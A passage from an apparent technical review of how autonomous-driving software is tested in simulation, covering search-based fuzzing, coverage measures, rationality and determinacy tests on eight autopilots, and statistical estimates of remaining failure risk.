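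The measure is more informative than a list of outcomes because it separates a collision while accelerating from a collision while slowing down. But it still describes the circumstances of a failure, and only in terms of where the other vehicles are and what the driverless car is doing. It has no variables for weather, visibility or sensor errors.

The researchers also ran Causal-Fuzzer with parts of it switched off. Without the feedback on new causal relationships, it found 11.0 combinations. When it chose at random which vehicles to alter, it found 7.9. Most of the gain in combinations seems to come from altering the vehicles that affect the driverless car, and relatively little from rewarding new relationships.

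### Why many failures can be poor coverage

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) provide the best direct evidence against assuming that a guided search finds more varied failures. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, they examined NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that testers often use for complex systems. It keeps a population of scenarios, combines and alters the better ones, and replaces the worse ones over many generations.

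NSGA-II is a search algorithm that can optimize several objectives at once. One test used it on an automated parking system from industry, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. A scenario was worse the closer the car came to the pedestrian and the faster it was moving at that moment. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as bad on both objectives and worse on one. The algorithm searches for the Pareto front, which is the set of scenarios that no other scenario dominates.

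Sorokin and colleagues argue that searching for the Pareto front is unsuitable for covering all the failures. When the two objectives are distance and speed, the failures fill an area on a graph, while the Pareto front is at most a line along the edge of that area. In general, m objectives give a failure region with m dimensions and a front with at most m − 1. A search that finds the front perfectly will therefore concentrate on the most extreme failures and miss most of the milder ones.

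To measure coverage, they first needed to know where the failures were. They varied three inputs of the parking scenario (the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the time at which the pedestrian started walking) in 25 steps each. This gave 15,625 scenarios, which took about 43 hours to run. They then gave each method 2,000 scenarios and calculated the average distance from each known failure to the nearest one that the method had found:

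coverage distance = (1/N) × Σ d, summed over N known failures

A lower figure means better coverage. Failure was defined in three ways, from loose to strict. The counts below come from a single run of each method, and the distances are averages over ten runs. OMOPSO is another multi-objective search, based on the movement of swarms.

| Method | Failures found (loose definition) | Coverage distance (loose) | Failures found (strict definition) | Coverage distance (strict) |
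|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 89 | 0.073 | 10 | 0.272 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 | 5 | 0.451 |
| Diversified NSGA-II | 137 | 0.153 | 69 | 0.313 |
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 | 111 | 0.438 |

NSGA-II found nearly five times as many failures as random testing under the loose definition of failure, but they were bunched together, and its coverage was about three times worse. The diversified version also rewarded scenarios that were unlike earlier ones and regularly replaced the weakest members of the population with random scenarios, which on average closed about half the gap to random testing. It was tested on the parking system and a program that recognises handwritten digits, with three definitions of failure for each. It was significantly worse than random testing in four of the six cases and not significantly different in the other two.

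This is good evidence that the number of failures found can be a misleading guide to their variety. It is weaker evidence for using random testing on a mature system. Under the loose definition, 3.6% of all the parking scenarios were failures, so random testing found many. Under the strict definition, only 0.4% were failures, and random testing's advantage over NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant. If failures were much rarer still, 2,000 random scenarios would probably include none, so a guided search would be more useful even if the failures it found were clustered.

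Good coverage of the inputs also does not guarantee that the failures have different causes. The whole failure region in the parking scenario could come from one defect, such as braking too late for a pedestrian who steps out from behind something. In that case, the 89 scattered failures and the 429 bunched ones would all have the same cause, though the scattered ones would still better show engineers how far the problem extends.

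### Testing situation coverage with planted faults

Researchers can test whether a method finds failures with different causes by planting known faults in the software and counting how many the method detects. Hawkins and Alexander (2019) did this at the University of York in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*. Their simulated car had to find a target on a map of roads and junctions. It was not supposed to hit parked or moving cars, leave the road, or cross into the other lane without good reason.

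The study tested whether situation coverage, which Alexander and colleagues proposed in 2015, would find more kinds of faults than random generation in the same computing time. It defined a situation by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the junction before it. Each distance had six levels, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible situations. The coverage method generated maps at random but simulated only those that represented a situation no earlier map had covered. Both methods ran each map they kept seven times, with a different planted fault each time.

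The coverage method reached about 80% of the situations and random generation reached 36%. Both detected all seven faults. The coverage method detected an average of 5.05 faults per map, against 4.50 for random generation. But random generation's maps tended to have shorter routes, so it ran about 218 maps in the time the coverage method ran about 170. It therefore detected faults more often in total, about 980 times compared with 860.

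In further trials, differences in situation coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs detected a fault (r² = 0.17).

Hawkins and Alexander give good reasons why this may not have been a fair test. The car's software was immature, and about a third of runs included an accident even without a planted fault. To get a clear signal, they used only seven of their 20 prepared faults, choosing ones that were easy to trigger. Random testing could detect all seven, so coverage could not do better. Accidents from other defects also inflated the results, because they could be wrongly attributed to a planted fault.

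The three distances also poorly represent the causes of hazards, because none of them describes what other vehicles do or what the car can see. The coverage method had its largest advantage on two faults that affected the car only while it was overtaking. Its detection rate for these faults was about 16 percentage points higher, probably because its longer routes gave the car more chances to overtake. If the testers had made overtaking a separate situation, they could have tested those faults directly.

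### Failures that the car could not have prevented

Some of the failures a search records are false rejections, which occur in situations that the system could not have handled within its design conditions. They are not evidence of a defect in the car. Suppose the driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second when an oncoming car swerves into its lane 10 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the driverless car would need 25 metres to stop. If it also has no room to steer away, it will crash however good its software is.

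A search can produce many scenarios in which another car drives straight into the tested one. If the search scores scenarios only by the distance between vehicles, such a collision gets the best possible score, so the program keeps that behaviour and builds on it.

Li and colleagues counted how many accidents found by two search tools were attributable to the other vehicles. The count was 151 of 192 (79%) for AV-Fuzzer and 10 of 31 (32%) for DriveFuzz. The remaining 41 and 21 accidents, including any duplicates, might reveal a problem in the autopilot.

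Tang and colleagues compared their method, Causal-Fuzzer, with several others, including AV-Fuzzer. If other vehicles caused the same share of accidents in their experiment, only about 8 of AV-Fuzzer's 36.4 violations were Apollo's fault. Causal-Fuzzer's 98.4 violations also include collisions caused by other vehicles. The researchers recorded who caused each collision, based on the vehicles' speeds and whether one had crossed a lane, but they do not report how many of the 98.4 were Apollo's fault.

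Discarding every collision blamed on another vehicle could hide defects in the driverless car. For example, if the driverless car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it, the collision may be blamed on the car behind, although the needless braking is a defect. A more useful test is whether the driverless car could have avoided the collision. Giamattei and colleagues describe a method by Calò and others that searches for a collision and then for a different configuration of the driving system that would have avoided it. If the search finds none, the collision may still have been avoidable with a configuration it did not try.

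DoppelTest reduces the problem in another way. It runs the same autopilot on every vehicle, so a collision usually means that at least one copy did something wrong. But the tests then contain no careless human drivers, whom the car will meet on the road.

### Failures that do not happen again

A simulated scenario can also end differently from one run to the next. The autopilot and the simulator are often separate programs that exchange messages, and a small delay in a message can change when the car brakes. At 20 metres per second, the car travels an extra metre during a delay of 0.05 seconds. That metre makes no difference in most scenarios, but it can in those a search is designed to find, where the cars only just hit or miss each other.

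Suppose a search runs 500 scenarios once each, and each has a 4% chance of ending in a collision because of timing alone. The search will report about 20 collisions. If the developer runs those 20 scenarios again, on average fewer than one will end in a collision. The search may also discard a scenario in which the car fails half the time, because the car may pass the single run.

The developer should therefore run each reported failure several more times, even at nine minutes a run, and record how often the car fails. A failure in one run out of ten is still a problem if the scenario is common. Hawkins and Alexander avoided unstable results by storing the starting values of the random number generators, so that they could reproduce any run exactly. Exact replay is very helpful for finding the cause of a failure, but it repeats only one of the possible outcomes. To estimate how often the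 car fails in that scenario, the tester has to let the timing and the other random elements vary.

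## What a passed scenario says about untested ones

A developer who tests a car in a few hundred scenarios wants to know how it would perform in many thousands of others. The developer can infer this statistically if the scenarios are a random sample of real use, but if they were picked for their difficulty, the inference depends on an assumption about how the car behaves. Li and colleagues identify two such assumptions, which they think most test methods take for granted.

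The first property is rationality, which means that an autopilot that passes a hard test also passes easier tests of the same kind. The second is determinacy, which means that an autopilot that passes a manoeuvre from the start also passes when the test begins partway through it. For example, a car that brakes safely from 30 metres per second slows to 27.5 on the way. If its autopilot is determinate, the car also stops safely when a test starts at that point and speed.

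The same research group had earlier used the first assumption to choose its tests. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) selects test cases using "rationality assumptions that any well-designed autopilot must satisfy". Some of that study's results already conflicted with the assumption. By 2025, the group had results from eight autopilots, five of which were not rational.

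### Which of two tests is harder

To check for rationality, a tester needs a criticality order, which ranks tests by difficulty. Li and colleagues base theirs on the safe responses that each test leaves open. A response is the whole sequence of positions and speeds that the driverless car goes through. If two tests have the same road layout and the same starting state for the driverless car, test A is at least as hard as test B when

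safe responses to A ⊆ safe responses to B

Any response that is safe in A is also safe in B. Some pairs of tests can't be ordered this way. For example, if the other car is closer in one merge and a vehicle blocking the road ahead is closer in another, each merge may allow a response that would cause a crash in the other one.

Li and colleagues argue that a merge always gets harder, in this sense, when the other car starts closer or drives faster. This is true if the driverless car stops before the merge point or goes first, but not if it slips in behind the other car. For example, the car that ignores all traffic passes when the other car starts 60 metres away, because the other car leaves the critical zone just before the driverless car enters. If the other car starts 80 metres away, which should be easier, the two collide. A tester therefore has to check how the car passed before drawing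 conclusions about easier cases.

### The hardest merge in which the car can still go first

To create the hardest merge, the tester has the other car drive at the speed limit throughout and places a stationary vehicle on the main road beyond the merge point. Traffic that obeys the rules could make the merge harder only by starting closer.

That leaves four numbers. The driverless car starts at distance x_e from the merge point with speed v_e, the other car starts at distance x_a, and the stationary vehicle is at distance x_f beyond the merge point. The speed limit on the main road is v_l. Three functions describe what the driverless car can physically do:

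- B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v.
- TA(x, v) is the time it needs to cover distance x while accelerating from speed v.
- VA(x, v) is the speed it has reached by the end of that distance.

These functions give exact conditions for the car's two safe choices. It can wait if

B(v_e) ≤ x_e

To go first, it has to meet two conditions, one for the other car and one for the stationary vehicle:

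TA(x_e, v_e) ≤ x_a / v_l

B(VA(x_e, v_e)) ≤ x_f

The hardest feasible merge is the one in which both conditions only just hold. This gives the two limit distances:

x̂_a = v_l × TA(x_e, v_e)

x̂_f = B(VA(x_e, v_e))

Suppose the car accelerates at a constant 2 metres per second squared and brakes at a constant 5. It starts 40 metres from the merge point at 10 metres per second, and the speed limit on the main road is 20 metres per second.

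1. To stop, the car needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres. It has 40, so it can wait.
2. If it accelerates instead, it reaches the merge point at √(10² + 2 × 2 × 40) ≈ 16.1 metres per second.
3. This takes (16.1 − 10) / 2 ≈ 3.06 seconds, during which the other car covers about 61 metres. So x̂_a is 61 metres.
4. From 16.1 metres per second, the car needs 260 / 10 = 26 metres to stop. So x̂_f is 26 metres.

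If the other car starts less than 61 metres away, the driverless car has to let it go first. If it starts more than 80 metres away, the driverless car goes first without changing speed, so passing the test would be a false acceptance. Only starting distances between 61 and 80 metres test whether the driverless car can speed up enough to go first.

These limits are optimistic because the formula treats both cars as points. At exactly 61 metres, they would arrive at the merge point together. If a critical zone extends 5 metres on each side of the merge point, the driverless car must leave it before the other car enters, which raises the limit to about 72 metres. The other car must also avoid hitting the driverless car from behind once they share a lane. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by adding the other car's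 whole braking distance. That is 40 metres here if it brakes equally hard, which raises the limit from 61 to 101 metres. The later paper leaves this term out.

The choice of formula affects where going first becomes possible, but the test is fair under any of these formulas because the driverless car has 40 metres to stop and needs only 10. If the car pulls out and causes a crash, failing it is not a false rejection.

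With the same numbers, an autopilot could behave irrationally. Suppose it accelerates as hard as it can when the other car starts 75 metres away, and clears the critical zone just in time. When the other car starts 90 metres away, the planner calculates that there is no need to hurry and holds its speed, so the two cars are in the zone together. Maximum acceleration would also have worked at 90 metres.

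### What one hard test could replace

If an autopilot is rational, a single pass at the limit covers many merges. Suppose the tester varies the other car's distance from 73 metres, just above the limit, to 200, and the stationary vehicle's from 33 to 200, both in steps of one metre. (The second range starts at 33 instead of 26 because the car now accelerates until it leaves the critical zone, 5 metres beyond the merge point, and needs 28 metres to stop from there.) That gives 128 × 168 = 21,504 merges, all at least as easy as the one at 73 and 33 metres, so a rational autopilot that safely goes first in that merge passes the rest too.

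If the system were deterministic, the tester would not need to repeat the test for every starting distance, because a pass from 40 metres away would also cover each later point in the same run.

The starting speed still varies, but Li and colleagues show that the tester can divide its range into intervals if starting faster always gets the car to the merge point sooner and at a higher speed. For an interval from 8 to 10 metres per second, the slower speed sets the minimum distance for the other car, about 70 metres in the simple formula. The faster speed sets the minimum distance for the stationary vehicle, 26 metres. If both distances are above these minimums, the car can safely go first from any speed in the interval.

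The division leaves out some feasible merges. For example, a car starting at 10 metres per second could go first with the other car 65 metres away. Narrower intervals leave out fewer merges, and the tester can calculate the share covered. That share would be a much better measure of coverage than a count of miles, but it is valid only if the autopilot has both properties.

### Tests on eight autopilots

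Four of the eight autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, and those built into the Carla and LGSVL simulators) are modular, with separate software for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are end-to-end systems, in which neural networks turn sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and braking commands. Each autopilot drove in four types of scenario: a merge at a yield sign, a lane change, an intersection with yield signs, and an intersection with traffic lights.

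The testers placed the other vehicles at distances around the calculated limits and recorded where the autopilot switched from waiting to going. They distinguished four kinds of failure:

- In a transition failure, the autopilot behaves unsafely near the switch from waiting to going.
- In an irrational safety failure, it behaves unsafely in an easier case after passing a harder one.
- In irrational overcaution, it waits in an easier case although it went safely in a harder one.
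- In an overall failure, it fails from a given starting position and speed however far away the other vehicles are.

The table shows selected results. Each percentage is a share of the test cases the autopilot faced in that type of scenario.

| Autopilot | Transition failures, merge | Transition failures, intersection with yield signs | Irrational failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 55.4% | 3.9% unsafe (lane change), 12.7% overcautious (merge) |
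| Autoware | 18.0% | 61.2% | None reported |
| Carla | 9.0% | 47.5% | None reported |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 58.1% | None reported |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 65.5% | 1.7% unsafe (merge), 3.8% unsafe (lane change) |
| MILE | 9.5% | 60.3% | 7.3% unsafe (traffic lights) |
| Transfuser | 6.8% | 71.5% | 4.2% unsafe (merge) |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | Overall failure | 4.9% unsafe (merge) |

The researchers count overall failures by starting state, and each scenario type had only two or four starting states. Autoware, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive never completed a lane change from any starting state, however much room they had. LGSVL behaved unsafely at traffic lights from all four starting states. LMDrive failed at the intersection with yield signs. The paper's table lists safety failures there from both starting states, but its text mentions only one and says that LMDrive also took the wrong route.

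A low rate of transition failures can be misleading. In the merge scenario, Apollo was by far the safest of the eight systems at the moment of switching, but in about one case in eight it waited when it should have gone. A tester who recorded only collisions would have missed these unnecessary waits.

The very high rates at intersections include runs without a crash. One of the safety rules forbids two vehicles from being in the critical zone together, and at the intersections the zone covers 20 metres of the driverless car's route. In InterFuser's detailed results, most of the unsafe runs broke this rule without a collision, so the rates do not mean that the cars crashed more than half the time. Having both vehicles in the zone is a good warning sign but much less serious than a crash.

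### Irrational, or just unreliable?

The irrational safety failures matter most for deciding whether a hard test can stand in for easier ones. All four end-to-end autopilots had them, but Apollo was the only modular one that did. This fits the idea that planning rules written by engineers are more consistent than learned behaviour, although eight systems are too few to settle it.

The detailed results for InterFuser suggest another explanation for some of these failures, which is that the outcome can vary between runs of the same test. The Carla simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation, so Li and colleagues ran each end-to-end test case five times. In one merge at the calculated limit, the five runs had four different outcomes. InterFuser safely went first in two runs and safely waited in one. It hit the other car in the fourth run and was hit by it in the fifth.

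Away from the limit, crashes were rare. InterFuser crashed in four of 195 runs when it started from rest with the other car 15, 20 or 25 metres away and had room to go first. Li and colleagues call these crashes abnormal because harder cases, with the stationary vehicle closer, had ended safely. But each crash happened in only one of the five runs of its case. If every run had the same 2% chance of a crash, a case would have about a 90% chance of passing all five. The harder cases may have been just as dangerous as the easier ones and passed all five runs by chance.

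In all four crashes, InterFuser's car had merged and stopped before the other car hit it from behind. Autopilots could drive several vehicles in this simulation, so the mistake may have been in following another car rather than in merging.

One pass is still not enough to infer success in 21,504 merges. If the chance of a crash were 2% in every merge, running each one once would produce about 430 crashes. But what the developer should do next depends on why the autopilot fails. If it reliably fails in particular easy cases, engineers should look for the faulty choice, but if it fails at random everywhere, they should compare failure rates instead of single pass-or-fail results.

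### Starting a manoeuvre halfway through

A car that always brakes at the same rate b is determinate. If it starts at speed v₀, its speed after x₁ metres is

v₁ = √(v₀² − 2bx₁)

If a new test starts at that point and speed, the car's speed after another x₂ metres is

√(v₁² − 2bx₂) = √(v₀² − 2b(x₁ + x₂))

This is the speed it would have had without the interruption. A test of braking from v₀ therefore covers every later point on the same braking curve.

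Li and colleagues found that only LGSVL was determinate when braking, meaning that its stopping distance from a given speed did not depend on whether it was already slowing down. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test began at that speed than when it was already slowing down from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. A tester who had seen either Apollo or Autoware stop just in time from 30 metres per second could wrongly conclude that it would also stop in time if the test began at 27.5.

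None of the eight was determinate when accelerating. In one test, the Carla autopilot started at 5 metres per second and crossed an intersection safely ahead of the other car. Partway through, it had reached 6.3 metres per second and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When the testers started a new run from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided with the other car.

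Position and speed may not fully describe the car's state, however. At 27.5 metres per second, a car covers 26 metres in slightly less than a second. A short delay before full braking could explain most of Apollo's difference, because a car already slowing from 30 has already gone through that delay. Real brakes also take time to build force. If so, the autopilot might be consistent once the tester includes how hard the car is already braking. The practical warning still applies, because a driver may cut in front of a car whether or not it is already braking, and a test of one situation does not cover the other.

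### How far the results apply

All eight autopilots are openly available and were tested in simulation. Commercial developers may have better systems, and these experiments provide no evidence about how often those systems fail in the same way.

The end-to-end autopilots were also very slow, with top speeds of 4.0 to 6.5 metres per second (about 14 to 23 kilometres per hour). Li and colleagues note that driving this slowly could hide defects that appear only at higher speeds. The low speeds also make the comparison with the modular autopilots less reliable, since the two groups did not face the same traffic conditions.

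Each scenario has one conflict, between the driverless car and one arriving vehicle. The 2024 paper argues that this is enough because traffic rules make each driver responsible for a limited space, so a longer journey is a series of simple situations. But one of the group's tests casts doubt on this. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car should have made no difference. If extra vehicles can change an autopilot's choice, tests with one arriving vehicle are weak evidence about busy traffic. The 2024 paper also found that an autopilot could pass a test and then fail it after the testers rotated the whole scene on the map.

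Despite these limits, the experiments are good evidence against assuming rationality or determinacy without checking. A commercial developer could check for both without much extra work. After the car passes a hard scenario, the tester can move the other vehicles further away, or restart the run from an intermediate state, and see whether the car still passes. The tester doesn't need to know the exact limit distances. A single repeatable failure shows that the car isn't rational, though passing every check doesn't prove that it is.

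### Designing autopilots that are easier to test

Li and colleagues recommend that developers build both properties into the design. For determinacy, the software can use a single transition function at every step to compute the car's next state from the current state of the car and its surroundings. Because the next step depends only on the current state, restarting from an intermediate state produces the same continuation.

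This works only if the state includes everything that affects the decision. A useful autopilot stores some of what its sensors have detected, such as a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van. A tester who restarts the run would have to restore that memory along with the positions and speeds.

Rationality is harder to guarantee. Li and colleagues think a guarantee is at least theoretically possible in a traditional design process, where engineers could specify how the car chooses between waiting and going, but they find it difficult to imagine one for an end-to-end system.

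Sifakis (2026) takes a stronger position in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, writing that AI driving agents are not rational and that worst-case testing and coverage criteria do not apply to AI systems. He expects that such systems will never reach the assurance that mathematical verification provides for traditional critical systems.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Sifakis's. The 2024 study he cites covered only the four modular autopilots, and the later results show irrational failures in just one of them. The tests of end-to-end systems support him better, but they involved four slow research autopilots. They show that a developer cannot assume an AI system is rational, but they do not show that no AI system could be.

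Sifakis suggests that an agent with explicit knowledge of its goals, abilities and rules might make up for some of the missing assurance, because engineers could examine how it reaches its decisions as well as what it does. He calls this "merely a potential avenue, not a proven solution".

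## From scenario results to an estimate of remaining risk

A developer who has tested every class of scenario in a catalogue still doesn't know how often the car will fail on the road. Suppose the catalogue has three classes of merge: a clear view on a dry road, a clear view on a wet road, and a blocked view of the other car. One test in each class covers the whole catalogue, but a car that fails half of all merges would still pass all three tests about one time in eight. The coverage figure also doesn't account for how common each class is in traffic.

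Some researchers would still accept a car on the basis of coverage. In *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024) propose criteria based on how much of the parameter space the tests cover and how much uncertainty comes from dividing that space into separate test cases. They point out that a particular car's true probability of failure is unknown before it goes into service, so a criterion that needs it must rely on an estimate, which may be wrong. This objection is fair, but coverage does not replace the probability of failure, because it measures only the share of driving that the tests resemble, even if common situations are given more weight.

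### Weighting each class by how often it occurs

To get the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), the tester has to weight the failure rate in each class by how often that class occurs:

θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ, summed over every class i

Here θ is the pfs, θᵢ is the failure rate in class i, and Opᵢ is that class's share of all scenarios. The invented car from earlier sections had known failure rates. A real tester would have to estimate them from results like these:

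| Class | Share of merges (Opᵢ) | Tests | Failures | Estimated θᵢ | θᵢ × Opᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, dry road | 95% | 20,000 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 |
| Clear view, wet road | 4% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| Other car hidden | 1% | 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The last column adds up to 0.000335, as in the earlier calculation. Dividing all 112 failures by all 35,000 tests would give 0.0032, almost ten times too high, because the tests include too many difficult merges.

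The estimate has a variance of

Σ Opᵢ² × θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) / nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of tests in class i. This gives a standard error of about 0.00007. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the easy merges, where the estimate depends on just two failures. To make the estimate as precise as possible with 35,000 tests, the tester would run about 78% of them in the easy class, even though hidden cars cause most of the failures. Someone looking for defects would do the opposite.

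Even if the car had passed all 20,000 easy merges, its failure rate on them could still be as high as 0.00015 by the 3/n rule, so the tester could not enter zero for that class. A rate that high would add 0.00014 to θ.

The shares also need evidence, because θ changes with them even if the test results stay the same.

The tester can choose how many tests to run in each class, but the scenarios within a class have to be representative of real traffic. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) makes this a condition of its method for approving vehicles. If the tester chose only the most difficult hidden-car merges, the estimate of 0.02 would be too high.

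### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets the tester choose difficult scenarios within a class and then correct for having done so. Each failure gets a weight, which is lower if the tester made that scenario more common than it is on the road:

estimated θ = (1/n) × Σ F(x) × Op(x) / T(x), summed over the n tests

As before, F(x) is 1 if the system fails scenario x and 0 if it passes, and Op(x) is the probability of x on the road. T(x) is the probability that the tester draws x.

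Suppose the car fails in hidden-car merges only when the other car is 60 to 80 metres away. In traffic, 5% of hidden-car merges fall in this range, and the car fails in 40% of those, so its failure rate across all hidden-car merges is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The tester runs 1,000 tests, half of them in this range.

1. About 500 tests fall in the range, and the car fails about 200 of them.
2. These scenarios are ten times as common in the tests as on the road, so each failure has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.
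3. The weighted total is 200 × 0.1 = 20, and 20 / 1,000 = 0.02.

The estimate is correct on average, and as precise as one from about 12,000 random hidden-car merges.

The method can give a misleading estimate if the tester is wrong about where the danger lies. Suppose the car also fails in 1 of 100 merges outside the range, so that its true failure rate is 0.0295, and the tester draws 99% of the tests from inside the range. Only about ten tests fall outside, and the car has a 90% chance of passing all ten, which would leave the estimate near 0.02. If the car fails one of them, that failure gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, and the estimate jumps to about 0.115. If the tester never draws from part of the range, weighting cannot make up for the missing tests.

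The tester also has to know T(x). A search program that keeps any change bringing the car closer to a crash does not draw its scenarios from a known distribution, so the tester can at best approximate the weights for the failures it finds.

### Risk left after finding and fixing a defect

Testing also reduces the risk if developers fix what they find. Zhao and colleagues model this for a car with a single defect, whose failure region makes up a share q of the operational profile. They assume that one failure is enough for the developer to find the defect, and that the fix removes it without introducing another. The remaining pfs is then 0 if any test reveals the defect and q if none does. After t random trials, the expected remaining pfs is

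q(1 − q)^t

If the tester instead chooses tᵢ scenarios from each class i, and each has a chance dᵢ of revealing the defect, it is

q × ∏(1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the classes.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 tests and 100 classes of scenario, and the defect affects 1% of the scenarios in just one class. If the developer divides the tests equally, that class gets 100 tests, and the chance of missing the defect is 37%, however common the class is in traffic. With random trials, the chance depends on how often the class comes up. The table gives the expected remaining failures per million scenarios.

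| Share of driving in the affected class | Before testing | After random trials | After equal numbers per class | After half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 20% | 2,000 | Almost 0 | 732 | 0.05 |

Chosen scenarios leave less risk when the affected class is rare, and random trials leave less when it is common. The two are about equal when the class makes up 1 in 100 of all scenarios, which is also its share of the chosen tests. (Zhao and colleagues' text describes chosen scenarios as leaving the lower risk when the class is common, but their own inequality gives the opposite result.)

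A defect can also affect every class equally, as a perception error might. Chosen scenarios are then better only if each one is more likely than a random trial to reveal the defect. Suppose the car misreads a kind of vehicle that appears in 1 of 1,000 ordinary scenarios but in only 1 of 5,000 of the near-collisions the tester chose. After 3,000 tests, the chance of having missed the defect would be 5% with random trials and 55% with the chosen scenarios.

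Neither method is always better, because the result depends on where the defect is, which the tester doesn't know. Splitting the tests between them is a sensible precaution because, in the table above, it is never much worse than the better method and it avoids the worst result.

The model comes from *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), by Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini, which compared testing methods by how reliable the software was after the fixes instead of by how many defects they found. Their version allows for several failure regions and discusses fixes that only partly work. Hamlet and Taylor had already questioned whether testing every class of input justifies confidence in a program, in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). Zhao and colleagues cite their paper for the point that meeting a coverage target does not provide an estimate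 of the remaining risk.

The number of defects fixed is a poor measure of progress because some defects cause failures far more often than others. Adams's study of IBM software described "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once every 5,000 years. Fixing sixty of them would prevent about 0.012 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, about 17 times as many.

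### Kinds of scenario that nobody has seen

The weighted sum leaves out any class that is missing from the catalogue. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use the coupon collector's problem to decide when a catalogue is complete enough. The problem is to work out how many packets a collector has to buy to get every picture in a set, when each packet contains one picture at random. Here, the pictures are types of scenario and the packets are recorded scenarios from real driving.

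The tester counts how often each known scenario type occurs, then adds an imaginary type with a chosen frequency. A computer simulates drawing scenarios until it has drawn every type, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The results show how many recordings the tester needs for, say, a 99% chance of a complete set. If the tester has more real recordings than that and they contain no new type, a missing type as common as the imaginary one is unlikely.

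In one of Hauer and colleagues' invented examples, a highway record has 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. Ruling out a missing type that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios takes 46,561 recorded scenarios at 99% confidence, so the record is long enough. It is too short to rule out a type that occurs once in 100,000, which would take 512,982.

A much simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. A scenario type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 1% chance of not appearing in about 46,000 scenarios, because 0.9999^46,000 ≈ 0.01. The 3/n bound applies the same reasoning to failures instead of scenario types.

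The simulation requires more scenarios only when some of the known types are also very rare. For an invented city record, it requires 63,862 because it must sample the rare known types again. This seems stricter than necessary, since those types are already in the record. A record of 50,000 scenarios would miss a type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 only 0.7% of the time.

The method also considers one missing type at a time. A thousand missing types that each occur once in a million scenarios would together make up 1 in 1,000 scenarios. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the combined probability of everything missing:

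probability that the next scenario is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of scenarios recorded

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 scenarios of 40 types, and six of those types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next scenario will be of a new type is 6 / 10,000 = 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700. This is because a scenario picked at random from the record has a 6 in 10,000 chance of being the only one of its type, and the next scenario the fleet meets has nearly the same chance of matching none of those already recorded.

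If no type appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, even though some types could still be missing. The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts sort the recordings, because finer sorting produces more types that appear only once.

Both methods assume that the recordings are independent and come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Hauer and colleagues note, for example, that a team that collects more data in flat country is still unlikely to find the kinds of scenario common in the mountains.

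Both methods also estimate how often new scenarios will appear, not how harmful they will be. If the invented car failed in every unfamiliar scenario, the 0.0006 would nearly triple its pfs. If it failed in 1 of 100, the increase would be less than 2%. Defects can also go unnoticed in familiar types of scenario. Waymo's cars met stopped school buses thousands of times a week, so neither method would have counted those scenarios as missing.

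### How well simulated failures match real ones

Most scenario tests take place in simulators, whose errors affect every estimate of θᵢ. Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by comparing its failure rate with the rate in a limited number of real runs. The tester sets a tolerance ε and a confidence level 1 − α, and accepts the simulator if

P(|simulated rate − real rate| < ε) > 1 − α

In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points.

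| Simulated test | Near-misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 45 of 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 102 of 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 of 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

Doubling the simulated runs barely reduced the uncertainty, because most of it came from the 500 real runs. The confidence rose mainly because the second batch happened to include more near-misses. More simulated runs also cannot correct a bias in the simulator. If the simulated brakes are too good, for example, a million runs will give a very precise but wrong estimate.

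In the final step, the tester runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and gets a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the simulated rate. The 500 real runs alone are compatible with a real rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%.

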